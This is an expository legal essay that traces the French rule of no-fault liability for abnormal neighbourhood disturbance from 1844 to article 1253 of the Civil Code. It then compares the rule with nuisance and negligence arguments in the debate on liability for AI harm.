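# French liability for abnormal neighbourhood disturbance as a model for AI liability

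## How French courts created the rule, 1844 to 2023

In French law, anyone who disturbs a neighbour beyond the normal inconveniences of living side by side must pay for the damage, even if they did nothing wrong. Lawyers call such disturbances *troubles anormaux de voisinage* (abnormal neighbourhood disturbances), and the rule can be called the "neighbourhood disturbance rule" in English. The Civil Code of 1804 had no article on noise, smoke or smells from next door, so from 1844 onwards the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil cases, developed the rule case by case. Parliament added it to the code in April 2024 as article 1253. The nearest common-law equivalent is nuisance, which has since become part of the debate on harm from AI.

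Suppose a baker runs a compressor in the cellar of the shop. The baker has every permit and services the machine on time, but the noise keeps the family next door awake. Under ordinary French liability law, a person whose fault causes damage to someone else must make the damage good (article 1240 of the Civil Code), and fault includes negligence and carelessness (article 1241). Until 2016 these were articles 1382 and 1383, the numbers used in older rulings. The family would have to prove a fault, a damage and a causal link between them. It could not prove a fault, because the baker has done nothing that a careful baker would not do.

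Under the neighbourhood disturbance rule, the family has to show that the noise exceeds what neighbours must put up with, but it does not have to prove that the baker was at fault. This is a form of no-fault liability (*responsabilité de plein droit*). Another form, under article 1242, makes the person in control of a thing liable for damage the thing causes. The neighbourhood rule is unusual because it replaces fault with a threshold of tolerable annoyance that judges set case by case.

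### From a chemical works to a bakery cellar

Gatel (2024), the Senate's rapporteur on the codification bill, writes in *visant à adapter le droit de la responsabilité civile aux enjeux actuels* that an 1838 ruling on water seeping from a canal already pointed towards the rule. The founding case was decided six years later, in 1844. *Judicial Control of Land Use in France* (Zile, 1960) traces the litigation, in which a private hospital and two homeowners complained of smell, smoke and noise from a neighbouring chemical works owned by Derosne. The neighbours won damages in 1840 and again on appeal in 1841. Derosne then took the case to the Cour de cassation, arguing that civil judges could no longer decide how much nuisance a district must tolerate, because a decree of 1810 had sorted industrial establishments into classes and put them under the administration's control through permits.

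On 27 November 1844, the Cour de cassation upheld the neighbours' award for smoke but quashed their award for noise. The smoke award rested on ordinary fault, because Derosne could have prevented the smoke without making the plant less efficient and had not done so. On noise, the court accepted that factory noise could justify compensation once it became intolerable, but also that some industrial noise is part of life. It quashed the award because the Paris judges had not found that the noise was continuous and went beyond "the measure of the ordinary obligations of the neighborhood". Lawyers cite this ruling as the origin of neighbours' protection, even though the neighbours lost on noise. In 1845, the Amiens court of appeal applied the new test, found the noise excessive and ruled for the neighbours. The Cour de cassation upheld that decision in 1849, rejecting Derosne's complaint that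 nobody had shown any negligence.

The litigation produced a test based on the disturbance that reaches the neighbour, and established that an official permit does not extinguish the neighbour's claim, but it did not provide a convincing legal basis. The only articles available were article 544, on the owner's right to enjoy property "in the most absolute manner", and the fault article, which was a poor fit when the defendant had been careful. Commentators addressed this problem with what Zile calls "fault by implication", which treats harm greater than anyone ought to tolerate as fault, whatever the defendant's state of mind.

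Courts could also hold landowners liable for abuse of rights. In 1915 the Cour de cassation ruled against a landowner, Coquerel, who had put up tall structures with iron spikes beside the grounds of the airship builder Clément-Bayard, hoping to make him buy the land at an inflated price. The spikes had slit an airship. *Arrêt Clément Bayard*, a commentary from AHJUCAF, an association of French-speaking supreme courts, reduces the holding to a double test of intention to harm and absence of justification. That test covers little besides spite. Most people who disturb their neighbours are pursuing some advantage of their own, and many do not own the premises. According to the law professor Quézel-Ambrunaz, in *Les troubles anormaux du voisinage face à la protection des droits fondamentaux*, this is why the courts needed a broader rule.

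In March 1966 the Cour de cassation stated that even a legitimate exercise of ownership creates liability once the disturbance exceeds the ordinary obligations of neighbours. It applied this principle in two rulings on 4 February 1971. In *Epoux Vullion v. Société immobilière Vernet-Christophe* (1971), the Vullions' flat had been damaged when a property company put up buildings next door, and the Paris court of appeal had dismissed their claim because they had not proved fault. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision, holding that the company was liable without proof of fault because it had harmed its neighbours beyond what is normal between neighbours. The companion ruling, Brun, also about construction, held that someone who lives next to a lawful building site must accept the normal inconveniences but can demand compensation for anything above them. In a talk on the rule, Sanson (2017)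 said the courts adopted it because claimants were struggling to prove fault.

The Vullion ruling did not require fault, but it still cited article 1382, the fault article. The Cour de cassation separated the rule from that article on 19 November 1986 (appeal no. 84-16.379), in a case about noise from the kind of compressor described above, in the cellar of a bakery. When the court quashes a judgment, it names at the head of its ruling the law that the lower court broke. In this case it cited no article of any code, only a principle of its own: "nul ne doit causer à autrui un trouble anormal de voisinage". In English, the principle is that nobody may disturb a neighbour beyond what is normal.

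How far it had travelled from blame shows in the Cour de cassation's *Chambre civile 3, 16 mars 2022, 18-23.954* (2022). A couple bought a house on 26 January 2007. Five weeks later the woman living next door reported water damage, which experts traced partly to leaking pipes under the couple's land. The leaks dated back to 1997 and 2005, under the previous owners. The Paris court of appeal nevertheless held the buyers liable for 60 per cent of the damage and ordered them to pay more than €86,000 for repairs alone. They objected that the sellers should bear a share. The Cour de cassation disagreed: the action lies against the owner of the property from which the disturbance comes, independently of any fault, and since the disturbance continued after the sale, it did not matter who owned the house when the water first came through. (It quashed part of the judgment on a separate point, the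 buyers' insurance cover.)

### Damage, abnormality and a neighbour

A claimant must prove damage, an abnormal disturbance and a neighbour relationship with the defendant. Trial judges assess all three on the facts.

Courts have compensated neighbours for many kinds of damage, including cracked walls, lost sleep, a fall in the value of a house, and even the ugliness of scrapped machinery left for long periods beside their land. Proof that a regulation was broken does not replace proof of such damage. The Cour de cassation (1993) quashed a judgment against the owners of an intensive calf and cow farm because the lower court had inferred the disturbance from the breach of an administrative rule alone, without asking whether the neighbours had suffered more than they should normally expect.

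Courts decide most cases on whether the disturbance was abnormal, and they look first at time and place. The National Assembly's rapporteur, Le Peih (2023), in *visant à adapter le droit de la responsabilité civile aux enjeux actuels*, notes that judges more readily find a disturbance abnormal at night, and that the same disturbance can be abnormal in a town and normal in the country, or the reverse. Normal disturbances include cowbells in traditional cattle country, tractors at harvest time in a farming village, and household noise in an old, badly insulated block of flats. A man living near an airport lost in 2007 because he had not proved that the disturbance from aircraft exceeded the normal inconveniences of an airport.

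The disturbance must also be serious and usually lasting, although a single grave episode can suffice. The threshold is hard to predict. In 2020 the Cour de cassation let stand a finding that a wind farm was a normal inconvenience, although an expert put the nearby houses' loss in value at 10 or 20 per cent. The judges took into account a sluggish local property market and, more strikingly, the public interest in wind energy. In 2022 the Paris court of appeal found for residents of a district of detached houses after an apartment building went up beside them. The judges accepted that denser building was to be expected there, but found that this building had changed the residents' surroundings radically and permanently.

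Leading textbook writers cited by Le Peih say that courts generally ask what a normal, healthy person would tolerate and disregard the claimant's illness or nervousness. Courts make more allowance for a business's sensitivity. In 1969 the Cour de cassation held a factory liable for vibrations that disturbed a neighbouring maker of high-precision instruments, even though the instrument maker was unusually sensitive to them. Frédéric Rouvière, a law professor at Aix-Marseille, reads the cases more generously to victims. In *La pseudo-autonomie des troubles anormaux de voisinage* (2012), he adds a 2006 dispute between two hunting posts, where the standard was what an experienced wood-pigeon hunter would tolerate, and concludes that an allergy to a neighbour's fumes should not defeat a claim. The textbook writers' account suggests the opposite, and the rulings on business premises do not settle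 the matter for a private person with asthma.

The rule first applied between neighbouring landowners but now covers more parties. Tenants can sue and be sued, as can the associations that run blocks of flats. A landlord is liable for disturbances a tenant causes. In 1998 the court extended liability to a construction subcontractor, Intrafor, and in 2005 it described builders as "occasional neighbours" while the site is open. It has since narrowed this liability slightly, so that building professionals are liable only where their own activity directly caused the disturbance.

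The claimant must be in some geographical proximity to the source of the disturbance, but there is no fixed distance limit. Abu Orabi reports in *The Liberal Judicial Interpretation of Nuisance for the Protection of the Environment* that the Cour de cassation made an aluminium factory compensate a beekeeper 1,600 metres away for the effects of its smoke. It also held a sand and stone works liable for spoiling the scenery around a house several hundred metres away. The claimant need not be the nearest neighbour, which matters when a factory builds a taller chimney and its smoke passes over the adjoining houses to more distant ones. Abu Orabi also quotes a French judge who wondered whether western Europe had become Ukraine's neighbour when the fallout from Chernobyl arrived, but no court has decided a case on that basis, and the decided cases extend only to about a mile.

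### Why permits and good care are no defence

A defendant who has obeyed the law and taken every precaution can still lose. The reasoning goes back to Derosne, in which the Amiens judges held in 1845 that industrial permits exist for public order and safety. The administration's permission to run a factory therefore does not oblige the neighbours to bear the harm it causes. The Cour de cassation repeated in 2005 that compliance with legislation does not rule out an abnormal disturbance.

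Taking care is no defence because the judge assesses what the neighbour suffers. In Cour de cassation (2000), a woman's poplars had dried out the clay soil and so damaged the building next door. She seems to have done nothing wrong. The Cour de cassation held that the lower court did not need to identify a fault, since nobody disputed that the damage exceeded normal inconveniences.

Judges can award damages, order changes such as soundproofing, or suspend an activity until the operator has done the necessary work. In 2009 the Cour de cassation upheld an outright ban on a nightclub in a residential building that could not be soundproofed well enough. A permit does affect the remedy, however, because a civil judge cannot simply prohibit an activity that the administration has authorised. This limit became important once neighbours began to sue over mobile phone masts.

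### Risk and uncertain science

Neighbours can sue over a risk of harm before the harm occurs. In 2004 the Cour de cassation found an abnormal disturbance where the faulty layout of a golf course exposed a resident to powerful stray shots. Nobody could predict when the next ball would come, but one was certain to, and it might cause serious harm. In February 2005 the court ruled the same way on straw stored close to a house, because of the fire risk, and in 2014 it accepted that trees leaning dangerously over a neighbour's land could qualify. A ruling of 1 March 2023 limits such claims to risks that are highly likely to materialise.

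Everyone agrees on how golf balls and straw can cause harm, but the science did not establish that radiation from phone masts harmed anyone. On 4 February 2009 the Versailles court of appeal nonetheless found for several couples who had lived in the beam of a mast since late 2005. It held that the mast had "indisputably" created a feeling of anguish, which it inferred from the many steps the couples had taken against the mast. After more than three years of this, it awarded each couple €7,000. This reasoning avoids the scientific question, because the anguish was real whether or not the radiation was dangerous. A drawback is that people can strengthen their evidence of harm by campaigning more vigorously.

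The Tribunal des conflits, which decides whether civil or administrative courts have jurisdiction, closed off much of this route in six rulings of 14 May 2012. It held that a civil judge may not order an operator to switch off, move or remove a properly authorised mast, because the judge would have to reassess health risks that the administration had already assessed, in breach of the separation of powers. As Gatel sets out, civil courts can still award compensation for damage a mast causes, provided the mast is not a public work. They can also stop disturbances from a mast that breaks its permit conditions, or nuisances unrelated to public health and radio interference.

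Livestock farmers who claimed physical damage fared worse than the Versailles couples who had claimed for anxiety. On 18 May 2011 the Cour de cassation ruled against farmers who blamed a high-voltage line for illness among their cattle. They invoked the precautionary principle, which has constitutional rank in France. The court held that the principle does not change the burden of proof, so a claimant must still show that the damage is the direct and certain consequence of the line. Serious, precise and concordant indications can suffice without scientific proof, but the evidence on the herd was contradictory and the claim failed. Liability without fault still requires causation, so the absence of a fault requirement does not help claimants when science cannot connect the source to the injury.

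### Is abnormality fault under another name?

Most French scholars since about 1970 have treated the rule as a separate kind of liability with its own foundation. Rouvière thinks only the vocabulary changed, and that courts assess a "disturbance" exactly as they assess any other damage. On this view, even the cases on risk fit the general law, under which courts have compensated people living under an unstable rock and patients anxious that an illness will get worse. In each case the damage is the exposure to a possible event, and that exposure is certain even though the event is not.

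Rouvière treats abnormality as evidence of fault. Noise or dust becomes unbearable only if something has upset the normal course of things, and the claimant has already identified the building it comes from. A judge may therefore presume that the neighbour was at fault, perhaps only slightly, for instance by not thinking hard enough about how the activity would affect the property next door. On this view, "no fault" means only that the claimant does not have to prove fault directly. Rouvière draws a comparison with sport, another lawful activity in which courts treat an abnormal blow as a sign of fault. The theory also explains why the Cour de cassation applies the separate rule on liability for things to landslides. When a hillside gives way, no neighbour is exercising a right, so there is no conduct from which to presume fault.

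The majority answers that liability depends on abnormal consequences, not on a defective cause, and Quézel-Ambrunaz says so in almost those words. The disagreement can be tested in practice, because a defendant can normally rebut a presumption. If abnormality only raised a presumption of fault, a neighbour who proved impeccable care should escape liability. Rouvière replies that courts have refused to excuse defendants who merely lacked malice or were exercising a right, which is less than proving faultless conduct, and that a victim whose own carelessness was the sole cause of the damage does lose. Both points are accurate, but victims can lose for that reason under no-fault rules too, and no ruling cited in support shows a defendant escaping liability by proving care alone.

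The facts of the cases are also hard to reconcile with the theory that an abnormal effect reveals an abnormal cause. Nothing had gone wrong with the apartment building in Paris, which was just large, and the poplars were taking up water as trees normally do. A court could find fault there only by defining fault as causing too much harm, which would add nothing to the threshold. The 2022 case, decided a decade after the theory appeared, is also difficult to explain this way, because the buyers became liable within weeks of buying for pipes that had leaked since the 1990s. The Cour de cassation called them *responsable de plein droit* in that ruling, and Parliament chose the same phrase for article 1253.

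## Article 1253 of the Code civil since April 2024

Lawyers spent almost twenty years drafting articles to put the neighbourhood disturbance rule into the Civil Code. A working group under the law professor Pierre Catala proposed one in 2005, other groups followed in 2008–2009 and 2011, and the justice minister Jean-Jacques Urvoas published another in March 2017. Each article was part of a wider reform that never became law. Parliament eventually passed a bill that dealt only with neighbours, largely to protect farmers.

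Disputes over country noises and smells had by then become a national story. Neighbours had gone to court over church bells, a frog pond and Maurice, a rooster on the island of Oléron. In 2019 the deputy Pierre Morel-À-L'Huissier proposed a heritage list of rural sounds and smells, with a ban on suing over anything on it. According to Le Peih, a deputy from Brittany, the Conseil d'État, which advises on bills, warned in January 2020 that such an absolute ban could infringe the right to go to court. Parliament dropped the ban. In January 2021 it passed a law that recognised sounds and smells as part of the country's heritage, and it asked the government to study whether to add the disturbance rule to the code. Le Peih tabled her own bill in July 2023.

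The number of lawsuits against farmers was never clear. The justice minister, Éric Dupond-Moretti, told deputies that several hundred were pending (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du lundi 4 décembre 2023*, 2023). Sanson (2024), in *La réforme de la règle de l'antériorité*, quotes him telling the press that there were 1,300 "sterile" cases, but doubts that there was any flood of litigation. In the Senate, François Bonhomme spoke of just over a hundred new cases a year between neighbours, on all subjects.

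The case of Vincent Verschuere, a cattle farmer north of Paris, did have a large effect. Courts had ordered him to pay his neighbours €106,000, and the Cour de cassation dismissed his appeal on 7 December 2023, three days after the Assemblée nationale first voted for the bill. It held that the 2021 heritage law did not exempt farmers whose nuisances exceed what is normal. Farmers' protests spread across France that winter, and the bill became Law no. 2024-346 on 15 April 2024.

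Several senators saw little point in codifying settled case law. Gatel records Philippe Bonnecarrère's objection that judges had always adapted the code's broad articles to new situations. He gave the example of artificial intelligence, which was already raising questions about liability. Le Peih mainly answered that codification would make the law easier for citizens to understand. The rule existed only in case law while its main exception stood in a statute, so a citizen who looked up the law would find the exception without the rule.

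### The people who can be liable

Under the first paragraph of article 1253, in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à adapter le droit de la responsabilité civile* (2024), a person at the origin of a disturbance exceeding the normal inconveniences of neighbourhood is *responsable de plein droit* for the resulting damage. The rule covers the owner, the tenant, the occupier without title, the holder of a right whose main purpose is to occupy or exploit land or premises, the person who commissions building work, and anyone exercising that person's powers.

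The list mostly follows the 2017 draft but adds occupiers without title, who have no right to be in a building but can disturb the neighbours as much as a tenant can. The phrase about the "main purpose" of a right brings in people such as usufructuaries, who have the use of a property that somebody else owns. It also excludes building contractors, whom the courts had treated as "occasional neighbours", because their right to be on the site is for building there, not occupying it.

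Le Peih's reason for removing contractors was that either the contractor did something wrong, and the neighbour can sue for fault, or the disturbance comes from the work itself, and the owner should answer for it. The neighbour therefore keeps a no-fault claim against the person who commissioned the work but loses the one against the contractor, which could matter if the former is insolvent.

In *Amendement no 5*, the deputy Emmanuelle Ménard (2023) proposed replacing the list with "any person". She argued that this would follow the Cour de cassation's principle that *no one* may cause an abnormal disturbance, whereas a closed list excludes anyone it does not name. She mentioned contractors and also the associations that run blocks of flats, which a strict court might refuse to count as owners. Her *Amendement no CL2* (2023) had proposed the same change in committee, but nobody moved it,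 so the reply came in the chamber on 4 December.

Le Peih opposed the amendment because the bill was meant to limit claims against builders, and the minister agreed with her. Ménard objected that builders would not be the only people left out. Another deputy, Jean Terlier, then said that anyone creating a right must first list the legal situations in which it applies. The Assemblée nationale rejected the amendment.

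Neither reply is a good argument for a closed list. Parliament could have excluded builders by name and left the rule open to everyone else. The code does not contain the requirement Terlier supposed, since article 1240 makes anyone whose fault causes damage liable, without listing them. The deputies do not seem to have considered defendants with no connection to land, such as AI companies, but every entry on their list presupposes that connection. Sanson regards the list as the only real novelty in the article's first paragraph and expects it to cause new disputes over who the right defendant is.

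Parliament left judges to decide when a disturbance is abnormal. A failed amendment would have declared that the noise of children in playgrounds and schools is never abnormal. Le Peih objected that this would deprive people living nearby of any remedy, and the minister said that nothing is harder to define than normality.

Deputies on the left also tried to delete the words *de plein droit* as superfluous. Le Peih insisted on keeping them because liability outside contract can rest on fault, and the text had to make clear that this kind does not. Her reasoning is hard to reconcile with Rouvière's theory that abnormality is only a sign of fault.

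### When the activity was there first

The second paragraph of article 1253 contains the prior-activity exception. The defendant escapes no-fault liability if the activity existed before the claimant acquired the property or the right to use it, complies with laws and regulations, and has continued under the same conditions or under new ones that have not made the disturbance worse.

Suppose a couple buys the flat above the bakery in 2025, when the compressor has been running for ten years within the legal noise limits. They have no claim under article 1253, even if a judge would find the noise abnormal. The result is the same if the baker later installs a new compressor that is no louder. If the baker adds a second machine and the noise gets worse, the couple can sue. A family that was living next door before the first compressor was installed can sue in all these situations, because the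 exception depends on when each claimant moved in.

Courts had decided such cases for decades under an older version of the exception, which Parliament created in 1976. In 2016 the Cour de cassation refused compensation to people who had found pesticides in their wells, because the industrial activity responsible was there before them. A livestock farm that had grown from 20 animals to 400 lost the exception in 1990, and so did a clay-pigeon shooting club in 1997 after attendance rose. Sanson therefore thinks the new wording about worsening is mostly a change of vocabulary.

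A permit does not protect a defendant against a neighbour who was there first. A defendant who was there first can use that as a defence against newcomers, but only if the defendant complies with the law. For example, an established business that exceeds the noise limits in the public health code is liable even to newcomers. In 2007 the Besançon court of appeal put the burden of proving compliance on the defendant.

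It is less clear whether the exception covers activities that no specific rules govern. In the 2004 golf-course case, the Cour de cassation held that it did not. Le Peih assumed that this would continue and would keep private individuals' hobbies outside the exception. Gatel doubted it, because the new text requires compliance with laws in general. The president of the Cour de cassation's third civil chamber told Gatel that article 1253's reference to activities "whatever their nature" would extend the exception to private life. The Senate's law committee tried to restrict the exception to economic activities, but the final text does not include that restriction.

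The exception had many critics long before 2024. Geneviève Viney, Patrice Jourdain and Suzanne Carval, in a leading treatise, called the older version a kind of legal easement to pollute. In the chamber, the Green deputy Sandrine Rousseau disputed the assumption that people who move next to a nuisance have chosen it. She said poor tenants seldom choose to live beside a ring road, and she feared for residents like the fourteen who had sued the steelmaker ArcelorMittal over pollution at Fos-sur-Mer. Le Peih answered that the exception is the counterpart of liability without fault, and that polluters who break the law still have to pay. Her answer does not help a tenant who had nowhere else to go and whose neighbour pollutes within the legal limits.

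Makowiak (2024), in *Les troubles anormaux de voisinage font leur entrée dans le Code civil*, argues that the law's main effect was to widen the exemptions. The old exception covered a list of sectors, from farming to aviation, while the new one covers every activity, including those with no economic purpose. Sanson, by contrast, sees the new exception as the old one moved to a different code. Makowiak's view is more convincing, partly because the exception now covers claims by more people. The old text applied only to claims by the occupants of a building, so before April 2024 the owner of an empty field or a landlord living elsewhere could claim for a loss of value even if the activity had been there first. Article 1253 applies the exception to them too.

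### The separate rule for farms

Farmers have a further exemption in article L. 311-1-1 of the Code rural. A farm must still have been there first and obey the law, but it can keep its protection even if a change to the farm makes the disturbance worse. The change must either result from complying with laws and regulations or leave the nature and intensity of the farm's activity substantially the same.

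Gatel's example is a farmer who kept hens in cages until new rules required them to go outdoors, where the neighbours can hear them. Under the general exception, the farmer could lose the defence by obeying the new rules. Service-Public's *The notion of abnormal neighborhood disorder is more framed* (2024), the government's guide for the public, lists slight diversification and a modest increase in the number of animals as changes that are not substantial. A farm that went from 20 animals to 400 would presumably still lose the defence.

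The farming rule can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed, because courts can find noise abnormal even when it is within the legal limits, as Sanson explains. Sanson nevertheless thinks the rule adds nothing, because a farmer whose hens exceed the limits is breaking the law and so falls outside the exemption. This is true, but only of noise above the limits.

Makowiak worries that judges must now decide what counts as a "substantial" change, and that the principle in the Verschuere ruling may not survive. The Senate's law committee had considered and rejected the same test. It thought the test was too vague, open to constitutional challenge, and possibly no better for farmers than the existing law. In 2011, the Conseil constitutionnel could uphold the older exception on the ground that victims were still free to sue for fault, because the constitution then protected only fault-based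 claims. In July 2023 it extended that protection to no-fault claims, so an exemption may no longer reduce victims' right to compensation disproportionately. The final text still includes the test of substantial change, which is the part of the 2024 law most exposed to such a challenge.

### Remedies and rulings since 2024

Article 1253 makes people liable for damage but does not mention orders to stop a disturbance. Sanson expects judges to keep granting both damages and such orders, as they did before the article. Kohen Avocats, a Paris law firm, describes cases in which courts ordered demolition or building work, with a fine for each day of delay. A court will not hear a neighbour's claim unless the neighbour has first attempted conciliation, mediation or a similar procedure.

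The limit on court orders against officially authorised activities, which dates from a 1927 decision, still applies. In 1996 the Cour de cassation quashed an order closing a noisy garage because the garage came under the administration's system for classified establishments. The 2017 draft would have let judges take reasonable measures to end even an authorised disturbance. Le Peih left this out to avoid reopening the question that the phone-mast rulings settled in 2012. Gatel's committee wanted to write the limits into the code, but the final text omits them and they remain case law.

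The disputes have changed little. *Au secours ! La chaudière de mon voisin fait trop de bruit !* (Sanson, 2025) describes a claimant who lost a case about a neighbour's boiler and had to pay €6,000 towards the other side's costs. In November 2024 the Versailles court of appeal reversed that judgment and held the boiler's owner liable. In July 2025 a Paris court found against a co-owner who had deliberately blocked the watering of a neighbour's garden and thrown toxic substances into it, which would have been fault in any case. *Au secours ! Les oies de ma voisine font trop de bruit !* (Sanson, 2026) discusses a decision of the Aix-en-Provence court of appeal on a neighbour's geese, and presents article 1253 as the old no-fault principle in statutory form.

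Building work remains contentious. In a written question to the housing minister, published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy raised a recent decision that a crane passing over private land was an abnormal disturbance. The deputy feared the consequences for other building sites, since cranes in towns often have to swing over neighbours' land.

Causation still limits what claimants can recover. On 13 January 2026 the Montpellier court of appeal ruled on noise from a supermarket's cooling units. According to *Au secours les groupes froid du supermarche font trop de bruit*, a case note from the French noise-information centre CIDB, the court accepted that the neighbours had suffered from disturbed sleep and anxiety, but found the evidence too weak to link the noise to their other health problems.

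## Nuisance ideas in the debate on AI harm, 2016 to 2026

Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, brought nuisance into the debate on AI with a lecture at Ohio State University in October 2016. The resulting essay, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, circulated as a draft that year and appeared in print in 2017. Balkin argued that businesses using robots, algorithms and AI agents owe the public a duty not to be "algorithmic nuisances", meaning that they may not use their computing power to shift the costs of their activities onto other people.

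### Balkin's algorithmic nuisance

Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, set out the argument at more length, starting with people who have no contract with the firm that judges them. Someone who opens an account with a search engine or a social network has a relationship with that company, and Balkin would treat such companies as "information fiduciaries", with a duty, like that of doctors and lawyers but less strict, not to betray the people who trust them with their data. An applicant for a job or a mortgage has no such relationship with the company whose software scores the application, so any duty towards the applicant needs another basis.

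Companies may also feed credit scores into models that predict quite different behaviour, and other companies may build on the results. The people they score bear the harm through lost jobs and loans, closer surveillance, and more exposure to discrimination and manipulation. Some will change how they live to improve their scores.

Balkin chose nuisance over fault because much of this harm can happen without carelessness. Ordinary negligence law can deal with a firm that uses skewed data or a badly designed model. But a firm with limited places to fill can reasonably use a model that turns away many suitable people, provided the model lets in few unsuitable ones.

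Suppose a score wrongly marks 50 out of every 1,000 reliable applicants as risky. If one employer uses it, those 50 people can apply elsewhere. If every employer in town uses it, they cannot find work there, even though each employer is as careful as before. Balkin compares this to throwing a little pollutant into a shared river. In negligence, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Nuisance also covers activities that do harm because there is too much of them. Algorithms lower the cost of making judgments, so firms make more of them, and the side effects increase, as pollution does when factories produce more. Balkin's remedy is to make companies bear the costs they now shift onto others.

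He also thought pollution was a better comparison than intentional discrimination. In his view, it is a mistake to imagine a little person inside the program with good or bad intentions, and the law should deal with the companies that use the program.

Under Balkin's duty, as under the neighbourhood disturbance rule, a careful defendant can still be responsible. But the duty is much less developed as a rule of liability. In 2018 he wanted to show that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, does not prevent the state from regulating what companies do to people with algorithms. He used nuisance to justify regulation and did not draft a claim that a rejected applicant could bring. The river comparison also leaves open how much each company should pay when no single score did much harm.

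Omri Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* takes the comparison with pollution further. Most writers on data law worry about the privacy of the person whose data a company uses, and Ben-Shahar argues that they have largely ignored the effects on everyone else, including the disruption of social institutions. His concern extends beyond individuals who lose opportunities, the victims in Balkin's account, to systemic harm that may have no individual victim.

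### Public nuisance and its limits

Common-law nuisance has two branches. Private nuisance protects the use and enjoyment of land and is closer to the French rule. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, and it need not involve land. Public authorities usually bring public nuisance claims, and a private person can sue only after suffering a different kind of harm from everyone else. Public nuisance suits diffuse harm because one authority can sue on behalf of a whole population, including people who have each lost too little to go to court.

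Public nuisance originally covered problems such as blocked highways and waterways. Legislatures later used it to have prosecutors close brothels and urban gunpowder stores. More recently, states and cities have used it against the makers of lawful products, often to obtain large sums of money instead of an order to stop. *Slouching Towards San Francisco* recounts that every American state has sued companies that made, distributed or dispensed opioids, and that public nuisance was central to that litigation. Maury (2026), in *When Products Interfere*, describes multi-billion-dollar settlements with opioid and tobacco companies, followed by suits against the firearms industry over gun violence, fossil fuel producers over climate change, and e-cigarette sellers over teenage vaping.

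Public nuisance claims against social media companies have brought the doctrine closer to AI. The plaintiffs argue that the platforms interfere with the public's common right to health by addicting their users. According to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), such claims duplicate other remedies for the same alleged misconduct, and differences between state laws leave companies without clear guidance for designing their services.

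Many American judges and scholars have the more basic objection that no principled criteria determine when a company is liable. If the public has a right to health, almost any product that makes people ill could be a public nuisance. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, calls the result a "Super Tort" that makes businesses pay for social problems regardless of who caused them (ATRA, 2025). Some courts have accepted such objections and overturned large jury verdicts or ruled out public nuisance claims over products altogether.

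Maury replies that both sides focus on the wrong part of the definition. Defenders of these suits usually argue for a broad idea of a public right or say that the suits deter harm efficiently. Maury would ask instead whether the product, or a company's conduct in supplying it, interferes unreasonably with the public. He identifies three forms of interference from a survey of past cases and judges each by its consequences and by moral duties that do not depend on consequences.

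This narrows the dispute but does not settle it, because "unreasonable" can be interpreted as broadly as "public right", and a court that considers both consequences and duties still has to decide what to do when they conflict. The abnormality threshold in French law is open to a similar complaint, since rulings on wind farms and apartment buildings have been unpredictable. However, French courts also require a neighbour relationship, which limits the number of possible claimants. American public nuisance can cover diffuse harm because it has no such limit, but its critics distrust it for the same reason.

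### From public nuisance to negligence

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer from the American research institute RAND, includes public nuisance among the claims that AI developers might face. Its chapter on public nuisance is about two pages long, compared with twelve for negligence. The main findings concentrate on the duty to take reasonable care, which applies to AI developers without any new statute. A developer that omits safety practices common in the industry, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, is more likely to be found negligent.

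The paper also discusses harm spread across many states. The developer may face suits in several jurisdictions under different rules, and the damages may bankrupt it. Since no company can pay out more than it owns, the threat of liability may not make it careful enough about the largest risks. Replacing negligence with nuisance would not remove that problem.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of the three, has since written a long defence of negligence liability, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The article deals with foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. It compares negligence with three alternatives, none of them public nuisance: strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, product liability, and vicarious liability, under which a developer would answer for its model much as an employer answers for an employee.

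Ramakrishnan first argues that negligence covers more situations than product liability. A developer can cause harm by using a dangerous model inside the company, by failing to protect it from theft or by giving it away. Product liability may not apply in these cases, because the developer has not sold anything.

The second argument is that strict liability might lead developers to withhold models that do more good than harm. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps people who defend computer systems as well as people who attack them. Under strict liability, its developer would pay for the damage from attacks but receive nothing for much of the good the model did for strangers. In a negligence case, a court can consider those benefits when it decides whether releasing the model was reasonable.

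Ramakrishnan and Balkin differ most on whether careful companies should pay for the harm they cause. Balkin wants companies to pay for harm that grows with the volume of their activity, even when they are careful. Ramakrishnan fears that this will reduce activities that also benefit other people. Balkin objects only to costs that are "socially unjustified", which narrows the disagreement, because he too would have to weigh the benefits. He does not explain how. French judges face the same choice, and in the 2020 wind-farm case they treated the public interest in wind energy as a factor against the neighbours' claim.

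Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence leaves gaps. American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover acts by AI agents that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person did them. Victims may also find it costly to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when the model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide.

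Neither change would help the applicants in Balkin's argument. Their loss is mostly financial, and a score that works as intended involves no malfunction and nothing like a crime. The first American suits over foundation models do not involve such cases either. Most concern identifiable people whom chatbots allegedly harmed, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of them in January 2026.

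Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose their models' risks. The article therefore ends with a call for regulation before harm occurs. Balkin also had regulation in mind, but his argument started from nuisance.

### Two European directives

In Europe the debate has been mainly about proof. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who had to show what went wrong inside a system they could not examine. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about its system, and presumed the company was at fault if it refused. Once the victim had established a fault, the court could also have presumed, unless the company rebutted it, that the fault led to the system's output or its failure to produce one.

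Under the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, the victim would still have needed a fault, whether proved or presumed. Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) criticised this in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*. The proposal was published two months before ChatGPT came out, and they thought that easier proof would not be enough for language models that behave unpredictably, or for autonomous agents to which people hand over complex tasks. They argued that the risks inherent in AI could justify liability without fault across the EU. The Commission instead dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025.

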